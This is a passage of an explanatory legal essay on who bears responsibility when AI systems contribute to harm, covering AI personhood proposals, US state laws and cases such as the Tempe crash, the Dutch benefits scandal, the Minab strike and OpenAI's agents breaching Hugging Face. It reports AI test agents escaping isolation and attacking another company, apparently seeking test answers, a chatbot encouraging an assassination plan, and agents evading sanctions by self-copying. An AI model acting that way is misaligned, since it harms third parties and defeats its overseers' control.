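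The paper also discusses whether an AI system could be an accessory, which in English law is someone who intentionally helps or encourages another person to commit a crime. Very little encouragement is enough. One court said that a man could be guilty if he only answers "oh goody" when someone tells him of a plan to kill his wife. In a case from 2023, Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion chatbot that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, and the chatbot answered, "That's very wise." He later entered royal grounds with a crossbow, and the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason. A friend who sent the same messages, meaning to encourage him, could have been an accessory. But Chail had a guilty mind of his own, so the court could still convict him.

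For crimes like the camera theft, *The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes holding users and hired helpers liable if they acted intentionally or recklessly, and even without fault where the risk was common knowledge. It also proposes offences that require no fault for developers whose systems cause public harm. Punishing recklessness is sensible. If the collector knew that his agent had stolen before and gave it the same instruction again, he took an unreasonable risk. Courts in many countries also treat people who deliberately avoid learning the truth as if they knew it. This would matter for users like the participants in Köbis and colleagues' experiments, who got a machine to cheat by giving it a goal without telling it to lie.

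It is much harder to justify punishing people who were not at fault, especially the courier, who earned perhaps €15 and had no reason to doubt what he was told. Convicting him would publicly condemn him although he did nothing wrong. The camera's owner can get her property back without a conviction, because a civil court can order the collector to return it even though he honestly believed it was his. If the camera broke on the way, she could sue the collector or the agent's developer for its value, though she might first have to find out which of them could have stopped the agent from lying.

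## Should the law ever treat an AI system as a person?

The camera's owner can't sue the agent itself, because an AI system is not a legal person, though suing it might be easier than working out which human could have stopped it from lying. Lawmakers could change this without deciding whether the agent is conscious or deserves blame, just as they made companies legal persons without settling those questions about companies.

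### A bundle of rights and duties

*Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes two main theories of what a legal person is. On the orthodox theory, a legal person is anything that has legal rights or duties. On the bundle theory, personhood is a cluster of particular rights and duties, such as fundamental rights and the ability to be held liable. Under both theories, different legal persons can have different rights and duties. A company, for example, can sue and be sued but cannot vote or marry. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 because of its importance to the local Māori, and human guardians act for it.

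So it is more useful to ask which rights and duties, if any, an AI system should have. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The Commission never proposed such a law. Liebman knows of no country that recognises AI systems as persons, with the doubtful exception of Saudi Arabia, which announced in 2017 that a robot called Sophia was a citizen but never published documents to confirm this.

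### An agent that outlives its owner

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind make a practical case for giving some agents part of the bundle. They worry about agents that earn enough to pay for their own servers and keep running after their owners die. Suppose a programmer sets up an agent that interprets blood tests for five euros each, and it keeps running after he dies. Three years later, it tells a man that a dangerous result is normal. The man falls seriously ill, loses €300,000 in wages and cannot find anyone to sue.

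Leibo and colleagues compare AI agents to ships. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so maritime law lets a claimant sue the ship itself, which doesn't require anyone to believe that the ship is conscious. The authorities can arrest the ship, and if the owner doesn't appear and pay, a court can order it sold.

A simpler remedy would be to make a human or company legally responsible for every agent. Leibo and colleagues expect this to fail because owners die, hide behind anonymous companies, or argue that they neither controlled nor foresaw what the agent did. The last reason is weak because a legislature could make owners liable whatever they foresaw, much as employers are liable for their employees' negligence. Death is also less of a problem because someone normally inherits the owner's property, including the software and the account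 it uses, so the sick man could start with the programmer's estate. There is a better case for looking for another defendant when nobody can identify the owner.

### How an AI person would pay

One version of the scheme would require an agent to have a registration certificate before it could do business. A registrar would check who operates the agent, if anyone does, record its code and give it a permanent, non-transferable identity. Leibo and colleagues call such an agent "addressable", meaning that others can identify it, communicate with it and make it bear consequences. The agent might also have to hold money or insurance against future claims, which they call a "digital peculium" after the fund that a Roman slave owner could give a slave to do business with.

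If the blood-test agent lost in court, this fund would pay the man. The authorities could also cancel its registration. Other agents would then refuse to deal with it, and the companies that run large language models would stop serving it. Milder sanctions include taking a deposit or restricting the agent's access to communication networks.

An AI agent could try to escape sanctions by copying itself and registering the copy under a new name, much as a dishonest director closes an indebted company and opens another. The registrar would therefore have to record who or what created each new agent, and might put new agents from a sanctioned operator on probation. Copying also weakens the comparison with ships. When a court sells a ship, the owner no longer has it, but seizing one copy of a program leaves the others running.

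It is unclear whether such penalties would deter an agent. Alexander and Caviola (2026) suggest that an agent with goals of its own would need money and computing power to pursue them, so it might obey the law to keep those resources even if it couldn't feel fear. They accept that this needs much more study. But compensation doesn't depend on deterrence, because the fund would pay the man even if the agent didn't care about losing the money.

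### A person with an empty account

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant oppose legal personhood for AI. Liebman cites their warning that powerful human interests could exploit it. For example, a company could have an AI with legal personhood sign its contracts and take on its risks, leaving victims to sue an AI that has no money.

When a legal person runs out of money, its creditors may be unable to recover their losses from those who set it up. This happened in 1985 with the International Tin Council, which a group of states had created to support the price of tin. Its creditors sued the states in the English courts and lost, because their contracts were with the Council. Courts sometimes make the people who control a company pay its debts, but they do so rarely. If an AI agent runs itself, there may be nobody in control whom a court could order to pay.

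If the blood-test agent's fund holds €50,000, the sick man gets that and cannot recover the other €250,000. If an earlier victim has already emptied the fund, he gets nothing. A human who cannot pay can at least apologise or, after a crime, go to prison.

The Roman precedent strengthens this worry, because the peculium limited the master's liability to the value of the fund. If a developer could put €50,000 into an agent's fund and owe nothing more, the developer would have a good reason to assign its riskiest work to that agent.

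A legislature could prevent this by letting victims sue the AI person in addition to the humans responsible, never instead of them. When a ship damages cargo, the victim can often sue the shipowner as well as the ship, if the owner can be found. A similar rule for AI agents would leave humans as exposed to lawsuits as they are now, and victims would need the fund only when they could find no human able to pay.

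But then the agent may not need to be a person. In most countries a car must have a number plate and insurance, and the police can impound it. Many countries also have a fund for people injured by unidentified drivers. These rules work even though a car is only property, and similar rules for AI agents would help the sick man.

Leibo and colleagues could reply that a registered, insured agent already has a small bundle of obligations, whether or not anyone calls it a person. Much of the disagreement would then be about the word "person". The remaining question is whether agents should own money and make contracts in their own names. Alexander and Caviola warn that a powerful agent could use such rights to accumulate wealth at everyone else's expense. If agents could also vote, a company could create huge numbers of voters by copying one agent.

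The case for personhood is weak for the systems in the hospital and the clinic. Everyone knows who runs the waiting-list agent, so the woman whose biopsy it cancelled would gain little from being able to sue it as well as the clinic.

### The states that have ruled it out

By September 2026, Alexander and Caviola had counted bills against AI personhood in twelve American states since 2022, and laws against it in four.

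Idaho's law, in force since July 2022, denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". Liebman writes that the law's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, was mainly concerned about farming and natural resources, though she also told a committee about a planned brothel in Texas that would give its robots workers' rights. Her first draft denied personhood to all "animals" and "inanimate objects", which could have cast doubt on the personhood of humans and companies. She then revised the bill to protect both.

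North Dakota's bill began as a ban on legal personhood that covered even corporations. The version that passed in 2023 only defines "person" for interpreting state law. Liebman does not think it prohibits AI personhood, but Alexander and Caviola count it as a ban.

A 2024 Utah law bars courts, agencies and the legislature from recognising AI, plants, weather and astronomical objects, among other things, as persons. Its sponsor, Walt Brooks, said environmentalists were using personhood "as a weapon". The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, sued to overturn the law. A trial court dismissed the case in May 2025, ruling that it could not decide the dispute, but The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* still described the challenge as pending in June 2026.

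Tennessee's law excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and "any type of machine" from the definition of "person" in the state's code. It took effect on 23 April 2026, according to the law firm Orrick. The legislative tracker FastDemocracy records votes of 26–6 and 93–2. The sponsors also wanted to define "life" and "natural person", but the Senate removed those definitions, according to LegiList.

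In Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), Michele Reneau, one of the Tennessee law's two sponsors, mentioned chatbots on election ballots, companies exploring AI chief executives, and people who killed themselves after becoming attached to chatbots. The other sponsor, Mark Pody, wanted to separate machines from "God-created life". The law may keep chatbots from holding office, but it doesn't protect teenagers who become attached to them.

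Laws that deny AI systems legal personhood change little for now, because AI systems already lacked it. Alexander and Caviola explain that the main effect of these laws is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood later.

### Declaring that AI is not conscious

Bills in Missouri and Ohio would declare AI systems "nonsentient", meaning unable to feel. They would bar these systems from marrying, owning property or serving as company directors.

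Neither bill has become law. In Missouri, one House committee approved the bill 10–0, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) records a second committee vote of 9–0 in March 2026. The bill died when the session ended in May. The tracker ungovr attributes this to pressure from the Trump administration to leave AI regulation to the federal government, and to fears of losing nearly $900 million in federal rural broadband funding. As of summer 2026, the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* listed three committee hearings, the last in November 2025, and no vote. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the 2025–2026 session ends.

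Thaddeus Claggett, the sponsor of Ohio's proposal to ban AI personhood, wants to stop people from using "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a defence, according to Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). He also believes that only humans are made in God's image and that AI will never be sentient. Supporters of Missouri's proposal said that people easily mistake AI-generated content for something real and that the law should make clear that AI is not a person.

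The Regulatory Review objects that these legislatures are settling an open scientific question. It accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. But 582 AI researchers, when surveyed, gave a median estimate of 25 to 30 percent for the chance that any AI system would have inner experiences within ten years. The Regulatory Review suggests that such laws should expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a major scientific report should trigger a review.

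The objection fits the Missouri and Ohio bills better than the laws that passed. Idaho, Utah and Tennessee limited who can be a legal person without taking a position on who can feel. American states also deny personhood to dogs, which almost everyone believes can suffer. A later legislature can repeal any of these laws, but none of them requires it to revisit the question.

Declaring AI nonsentient also does little to achieve Claggett's main purpose. An employer cannot escape liability by pointing out that the employee who caused the harm is conscious. California's AB 316 already bans the defence that worries Claggett, without addressing whether AI is sentient.

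### Which human pays?

The laws in Idaho, Utah and Tennessee contain no rule about who pays for harm. If the tumour had been missed in Tennessee this summer, the patient could not have sued the scan reader, but she couldn't have before the law passed either. She would still have had to prove carelessness or a defect, and might have received nothing if she couldn't.

The Ohio bill does address who pays, but not clearly. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* makes "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible for harm. An "owner" is anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates the system, which seems to include the developer as well as the hospital. The radiologist is presumably a user, so all three might be responsible, and the bill has no rule for dividing the cost between them. The legislature's lawyer, Strohacker (2025), writes in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* that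 users are liable in one place and that users or owners are liable in another.

It is also unclear whether a careful owner would have to pay. One clause makes owners or users responsible for harm without mentioning fault. Another allows courts to treat poor supervision as negligence, but a patient would not need to prove negligence if owners always had to pay.

The Missouri House committee's version of the bill, *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769*, dropped the word "owner" and made the "deployer or user" responsible. A developer would pay only for a defect or its own negligence. But a court could read "user" to mean the radiologist who signed the report, and she might then have to pay for a mistake that her managers' schedule made likely. That reading would make Elish's moral crumple zone a legal rule. Even if they were negligent, developers and deployers that followed the bill's safety standards would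 not have to pay punitive damages, the extra sums courts award as punishment.

Alexander and Caviola point out that the laws already in force do not address whether something that isn't a person can run a company. Someone could set up a company and let an AI agent make its decisions. The agent could then spend the company's money and sign contracts in the company's name. The Missouri and Ohio bills would prevent an AI system from officially becoming a director or manager, but a human director could still approve whatever the agent proposed.

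A company can also protect itself without the law treating AI as a person, by putting its AI business into a subsidiary with little money. Under the Ohio bill, a victim could make the parent company pay only by proving, for example, that it had deliberately underfunded the subsidiary to avoid paying damages or had used it to deflect liability.

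## How was responsibility assigned after real harm?

Prosecutors, courts and governments have had to assign responsibility for harm that automated systems helped cause, mostly under laws that don't mention AI. Four cases turned out very differently: a death on a road in Arizona, a Dutch benefits scandal, a missile strike on an Iranian school and a cyberattack by AI agents.

### The safety driver in Tempe

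On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel to take over if something went wrong.

The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object or a bicycle, and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. With 1.2 seconds left, the software calculated that a collision was imminent, but it did not react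 for another second because the engineers had added a delay to prevent needless emergency braking. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency brake whenever its own system was driving. In simulations by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, that brake prevented the crash in 17 of 20 variations.

People chose the delay and disabled the brake, so the unpredictability of a trained system doesn't excuse either decision. Uber's defence was that a human would be watching, but Vasquez repeatedly looked down, and she looked up only about a second before the impact. The Safety Board found her personal phone had distracted her. Her lawyers later said she was only listening to a television show on it and had been reading work messages on another device. The police concluded that an attentive driver could have stopped in time.

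Vasquez therefore had a real chance to prevent the death, which the radiologist with thirty seconds may not have had, and she deserves some of the blame. But her managers could have foreseen her lapse, because people find it very hard to watch a machine for hours when they almost never have to intervene. Uber had put two workers in each car until late 2017, when it removed one. It had cameras facing the drivers but seldom checked the recordings. The Safety Board called Vasquez's distraction the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor safety procedures and Arizona's weak oversight of testing among the contributing factors.

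Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, for an undisclosed sum. In March 2019 a county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber, without explaining the decision in detail. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge gave her three years' probation.

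This is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, in which the nearest operator takes the blame, except that Vasquez really was at fault. It was unjust that she alone faced a criminal charge when other people had decided how much would depend on her attention.

### The Dutch benefits scandal

From the mid-2000s until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay far more childcare benefit than they owed. Some families lost their homes. If a family received €10,000 in a year but could not prove it had paid the last €200 of its own share of the childcare costs, the authority could demand the whole €10,000 back.

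In 2013 the authority began using a self-learning model to decide which applications to check. The model learned from past applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, and it gave each new one a risk score based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International (2021) explains in *Xenophobic Machines* that an official reviewed the highest-scoring applications but was not told why they had scored high. The official therefore had the final say but lacked the independent information needed for meaningful control.

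However, officials applied the rule that a small error could cost a family everything, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019. The rule did not come from the model. Many of the parents also came under suspicion through investigations of particular childcare agencies, which were unrelated to the model's scores. Without the model, the scandal would still have happened, though perhaps to somewhat different families. The model mainly led to more checks on people without Dutch citizenship, and under that rule a check could ruin a family.

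*Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), a parliamentary committee's report published in December 2020, criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned a month later, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won the election in March and he stayed in office. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation of the tax authority because they saw no sign that individual officials had committed crimes, and the state itself is largely immune from prosecution in the Netherlands.

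The state promised each wronged parent at least €30,000, and the Dutch privacy regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful use of nationality data. The fine was an official condemnation, but the people who had chosen the data paid none of it. The tax authority paid it to another part of the state with money from taxpayers, including the parents.

Some of the many contributors can reasonably be blamed as individuals, so this is not purely a problem of many hands, in which it is reasonable to blame the group but not any one member. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote a memo warning that the authority had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Anyone who read the memo and had the power to act on it met both the control and knowledge conditions from then on.

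### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Iranian officials say more than 150 people died, including around 120 schoolchildren.

The evidence is strongest on who fired and what they hit. *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the agency's own investigation found that at least one American missile struck the school. A fact-finding mission of the UN Human Rights Council also found reasonable grounds to believe that American forces were responsible. According to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (Geo News, 2026), the mission described the school as clearly identifiable and found no evidence of military use. The school stood next to an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval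 complex.

The campaign as a whole also relied on AI. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior American officials, the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program, helped identify the most important targets and choose the weapons. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the system helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

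Maven's contribution to this strike is much less certain, because the published accounts rely mostly on unnamed sources. In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the naval complex had probably been on a list of targets that the military compiled over decades. His sources said human analysts had missed new walls and a separate entrance in the satellite pictures, as well as public information about the school. But The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike, and that others missed the note because the military's computer systems did not share information.

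Later reports are more damaging. Three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", officials had ignored repeated warnings in the Pentagon's own targeting software to recheck old intelligence (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)). An unreleased Pentagon review reportedly blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Maven (International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026)).

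Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly also ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. But The Decoder reported that Claude, inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026).

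Amodei's first point may be true and still be a weak defence, since a person can approve a target without being able to tell that it is a school. His second point suggests a different problem, because a developer that cannot find out how a customer used its model cannot learn from the mistake or give the victims' families an explanation.

It is unclear how much time the reviewers had. Albergotti's sources said that people normally review such targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, but Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official whom O'Connor interviewed, calls the time available for review "exceedingly small". A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that rate is a poor guide to the time per review, because many people worked at once and had chosen many of the targets in advance. The information reviewers had may have mattered more than the time.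 Albergotti writes that those who saw only outdated material would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Even two days would not have helped them much unless they could compare old and new pictures.

If the school was already on an old list, Maven probably didn't create the original mistake, but it may have contributed by enabling attacks on so many listed sites so quickly, before anyone had rechecked them. Better use of AI might have prevented the strike. Albergotti notes that software can compare satellite pictures for changes and that an internet search would have turned up the school. Neither "AI did it" nor "humans did it" is a good summary, because people decided how fast to go and which checks to skip, while the software affected how many mistakes they could make in a day.

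### The Pentagon's missing findings

The Pentagon has not published the findings that could settle these questions. An official cited by Egypt Independent said that investigators submitted them in April to Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, and that they had since needed further examination because the failures went back years. In May the head of Central Command said that the full investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026)). In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly told staff that the report had been nearly finished for months but would not be released until after the midterm elections at the earliest (Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026)). The elections were on 3 November, and O'Connor wrote on 26 November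 that the Pentagon had still released nothing.

The UN mission accuses the United States of recklessness in attacking the school. It concluded that American forces aimed at the building knowing there was a substantial risk that it was civilian, and that their failure to update the information or confirm the target went beyond negligence. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's view that recklessness was enough to make the attack wilful, and so a war crime. President Trump said in June that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose. That may be right, but he was addressing only the charge of deliberate killing.

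The American investigation might show that the charge of recklessness is too harsh. If every reviewer saw a file that looked complete and no warning, the strike was closer to negligence by the people who had failed to connect the databases. If officials saw the warnings and went ahead to save time, the charge is convincing. The families cannot find out which is true, because one of the parties under suspicion controls the evidence.

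Crootof (2026) argues in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that neither American nor international law gives victims a remedy for accidental harm in war. Military contractors are also protected from product liability, which shields them from most claims. Crootof wants a way to compensate civilians that doesn't depend on proving a crime. She also points out that after a 2022 plan, the Pentagon hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm, and that it eliminated those posts under Hegseth. No rule of war required him to keep the posts, but whoever cut them can still be asked to explain the decision.

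### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company whose platform people use to share AI models and data. OpenAI's staff had set up the agents to test the cybersecurity skills of experimental models, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to California's later complaint, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)). Hugging Face thinks the agents were looking for the answers to the test. The agents accessed five of its customers' datasets.

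Nobody at OpenAI is known to have told the agents to attack another company, and no reviewer had to approve each step. Staff supervised the agents, so their control depended on noticing trouble and stopping it. Jacinta had only a few seconds to take over her self-driving car, but OpenAI had two and a half days, which should have been long enough for a company that was watching properly to step in.

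On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. He alleges that they endangered the public by knowingly developing dangerous models without the necessary safeguards, monitored their experiments poorly and misled people about safety. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, which may be Bonta's best evidence.

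OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and strengthened its safeguards (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Pointing out that other labs have identified the same problem helps OpenAI only if its precautions were as good as anyone could reasonably expect. It also makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that the attack was unforeseeable, because a problem every lab has identified is a known risk.

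The reports count in OpenAI's favour because they are a way of answering for what happened, and so far the company has explained much more than the Pentagon has. But Bonta also alleges deception, and explaining an accident doesn't excuse any earlier misleading statements.

If California wins, a court could order OpenAI to change how it works, return money it obtained improperly and give up profits from the unlawful practices. Bonta is also seeking a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court might count violations differently, for example by the number of people OpenAI misled. The penalties would not go to Hugging Face, which would need its own claim to recover its losses.

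The court has not yet ruled on any of this. This is a civil case against two organisations, so it cannot lead to a prison sentence.

### Gaps and escapes

| | Tempe | Dutch benefits | Minab | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the system contributed** | Failed to recognise a pedestrian, then delayed its reaction | Chose which families to check, partly by nationality | Helped to select targets; its role in this strike is disputed | Carried out the attack |
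| **Who had the final say** | The safety driver | An official; later the courts | Military reviewers and commanders | No human approved each step; OpenAI's staff could intervene |
| **Time and information** | Several seconds, if she had been watching | No reasons for the score | Reportedly old intelligence; review time unclear | Two and a half days; allegedly poor monitoring |
| **Who took the blame** | Mostly the driver | Ministers, officials, parliament and judges | The United States, in the UN mission's findings; press reports also blame Maven | OpenAI |
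| **Who was punished** | The driver, with probation | The tax authority, with a fine; the government resigned | Nobody, as far as the public knows | Nobody yet |
| **Who paid** | Uber, in a private settlement | Taxpayers | No compensation made public | Nobody yet; California's case is pending |

There was no responsibility gap in Tempe. Vasquez was at fault, and so were the people who left one distracted worker as the main protection against known weaknesses in the software. Uber paid money but faced no criminal charges, so it avoided public condemnation in court. Whether a company should be charged for this kind of failure is a separate question, but a lack of people to blame was not the reason Uber avoided charges.

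The Dutch case contains a real gap in explanation. If nobody could tell a mother why the model had given her a high score, even an honest official could not have answered her question. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this a moral accountability gap. The gap in blame was much smaller, since officials could have stopped using nationality and ministers could have changed the repayment rule. They escaped personal punishment partly because so many institutions had made the same mistake that each could point to the others.

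Responsibility for Minab seems to have been hidden rather than absent. People set the pace of the strikes, cut the staff and, if CNN's sources are right, ignored the warnings. The Pentagon may well know who they were. It remains possible that no individual can fairly be held responsible, if the failure consisted of many small, reasonable omissions over ten years, but the public can't accept that explanation from an organisation that withholds its own findings.

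The attack on Hugging Face comes closest to a responsibility gap, at least in criminal law. It fits Himmelreich's conditions because a system that can act on goals did something that would be a crime if a human did it on purpose, and no human seems to have intended it. But this gap concerns only the guilt of a deliberate intruder. If OpenAI had already lost control of its agents dozens of times, it had good reason to expect another failure, and running the test without better protection could have been negligent or even reckless. The first such incident, before anyone at the company had seen agents do this, would have been a better example of harm without a culprit.

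### Dividing responsibility for the missed tumour

In the missed-tumour case, the radiologist, the hospital, the developer and the regulator that approved the system all contributed. How much blame each deserves depends on details not yet given. Suppose the hospital's radiologists had complained about the thirty-second limit, but managers kept it to save money. Suppose also that the developer published its overall error rates but never tested the system separately on rare types of tumour, and that the regulator approved the system because it did well in a trial where radiologists could take as long as they liked over each scan.

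On these facts, the hospital's managers deserve the most blame, because they knew about the danger and could have removed it by changing the schedule. The developer deserves a good deal of blame, since better labels would have let the system catch this tumour and a separate test might have revealed the problem. The radiologist deserves a little blame for signing reports she knew she had no time to check. The regulator mainly owes an explanation of why it approved a system for busy hospitals on evidence from unhurried ones. Finding more fault with one doesn't automatically reduce the fault of another.

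An experiment could considerably change how responsibility is divided. An investigator could mix the patient's scan with ordinary ones, so that nobody expects a tumour, and show the set to forty radiologists without the system's verdicts. Twenty would get thirty seconds per scan and the rest five minutes. If 3 of the first group and 16 of the second find the tumour, the schedule probably made the difference, and the managers remain the most responsible. If 16 find it in thirty seconds, the reviewer missed something most of her colleagues would have seen, and her share of the responsibility rises sharply. Her share would fall again if most of them missed the tumour after seeing the system's "clear", because the hospital had then given her a tool that misled competent people. If only 3 in each group find it, neither she nor the schedule is much to blame for the missed tumour, though the managers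 were still wrong to ignore the complaints.

Other facts would change only the radiologist's responsibility. She is more to blame if she was reading her messages, or if she had doubts about this scan and could have sent it to a colleague without penalty. If she had complained in writing and her manager had threatened to dismiss her, she has almost no responsibility beyond the duty to tell the patient what happened.

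The hospital's responsibility depends most on what its managers knew. They would deserve much less blame if nobody had complained and the developer's instructions had recommended thirty seconds per scan. Much of the fault would then shift to the developer, which should have tested its own recommendation. If the developer had warned that reviewers needed at least two minutes, the managers would have no excuse.

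The developer's share would shrink if two radiologists had checked every label independently and a reasonable test on rare tumours had found nothing wrong. It would be much larger if the engineers had found that the system missed this type of tumour and a manager had removed the result from the report to hospitals, which would resemble California's allegation about OpenAI's undisclosed incidents. The hospital could then fairly say it had been deceived about the risk it was taking, but that would not excuse it for rushing its radiologists.

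None of this settles who pays, because under the liability rules a careful developer or employer may still owe the patient compensation.

The regulator saw neither the patient's scan nor the hospital's schedule, so its share of the blame is small as long as it asked for reasonable evidence and the developer answered honestly. But suppose six other hospitals had already reported missed tumours of the same type to the regulator, and it had left the reports unread for a year. It could have warned every hospital using the system before this woman had her scan, so it would deserve more blame than the radiologist, who had thirty seconds to read the scan and no way of knowing about the earlier reports.
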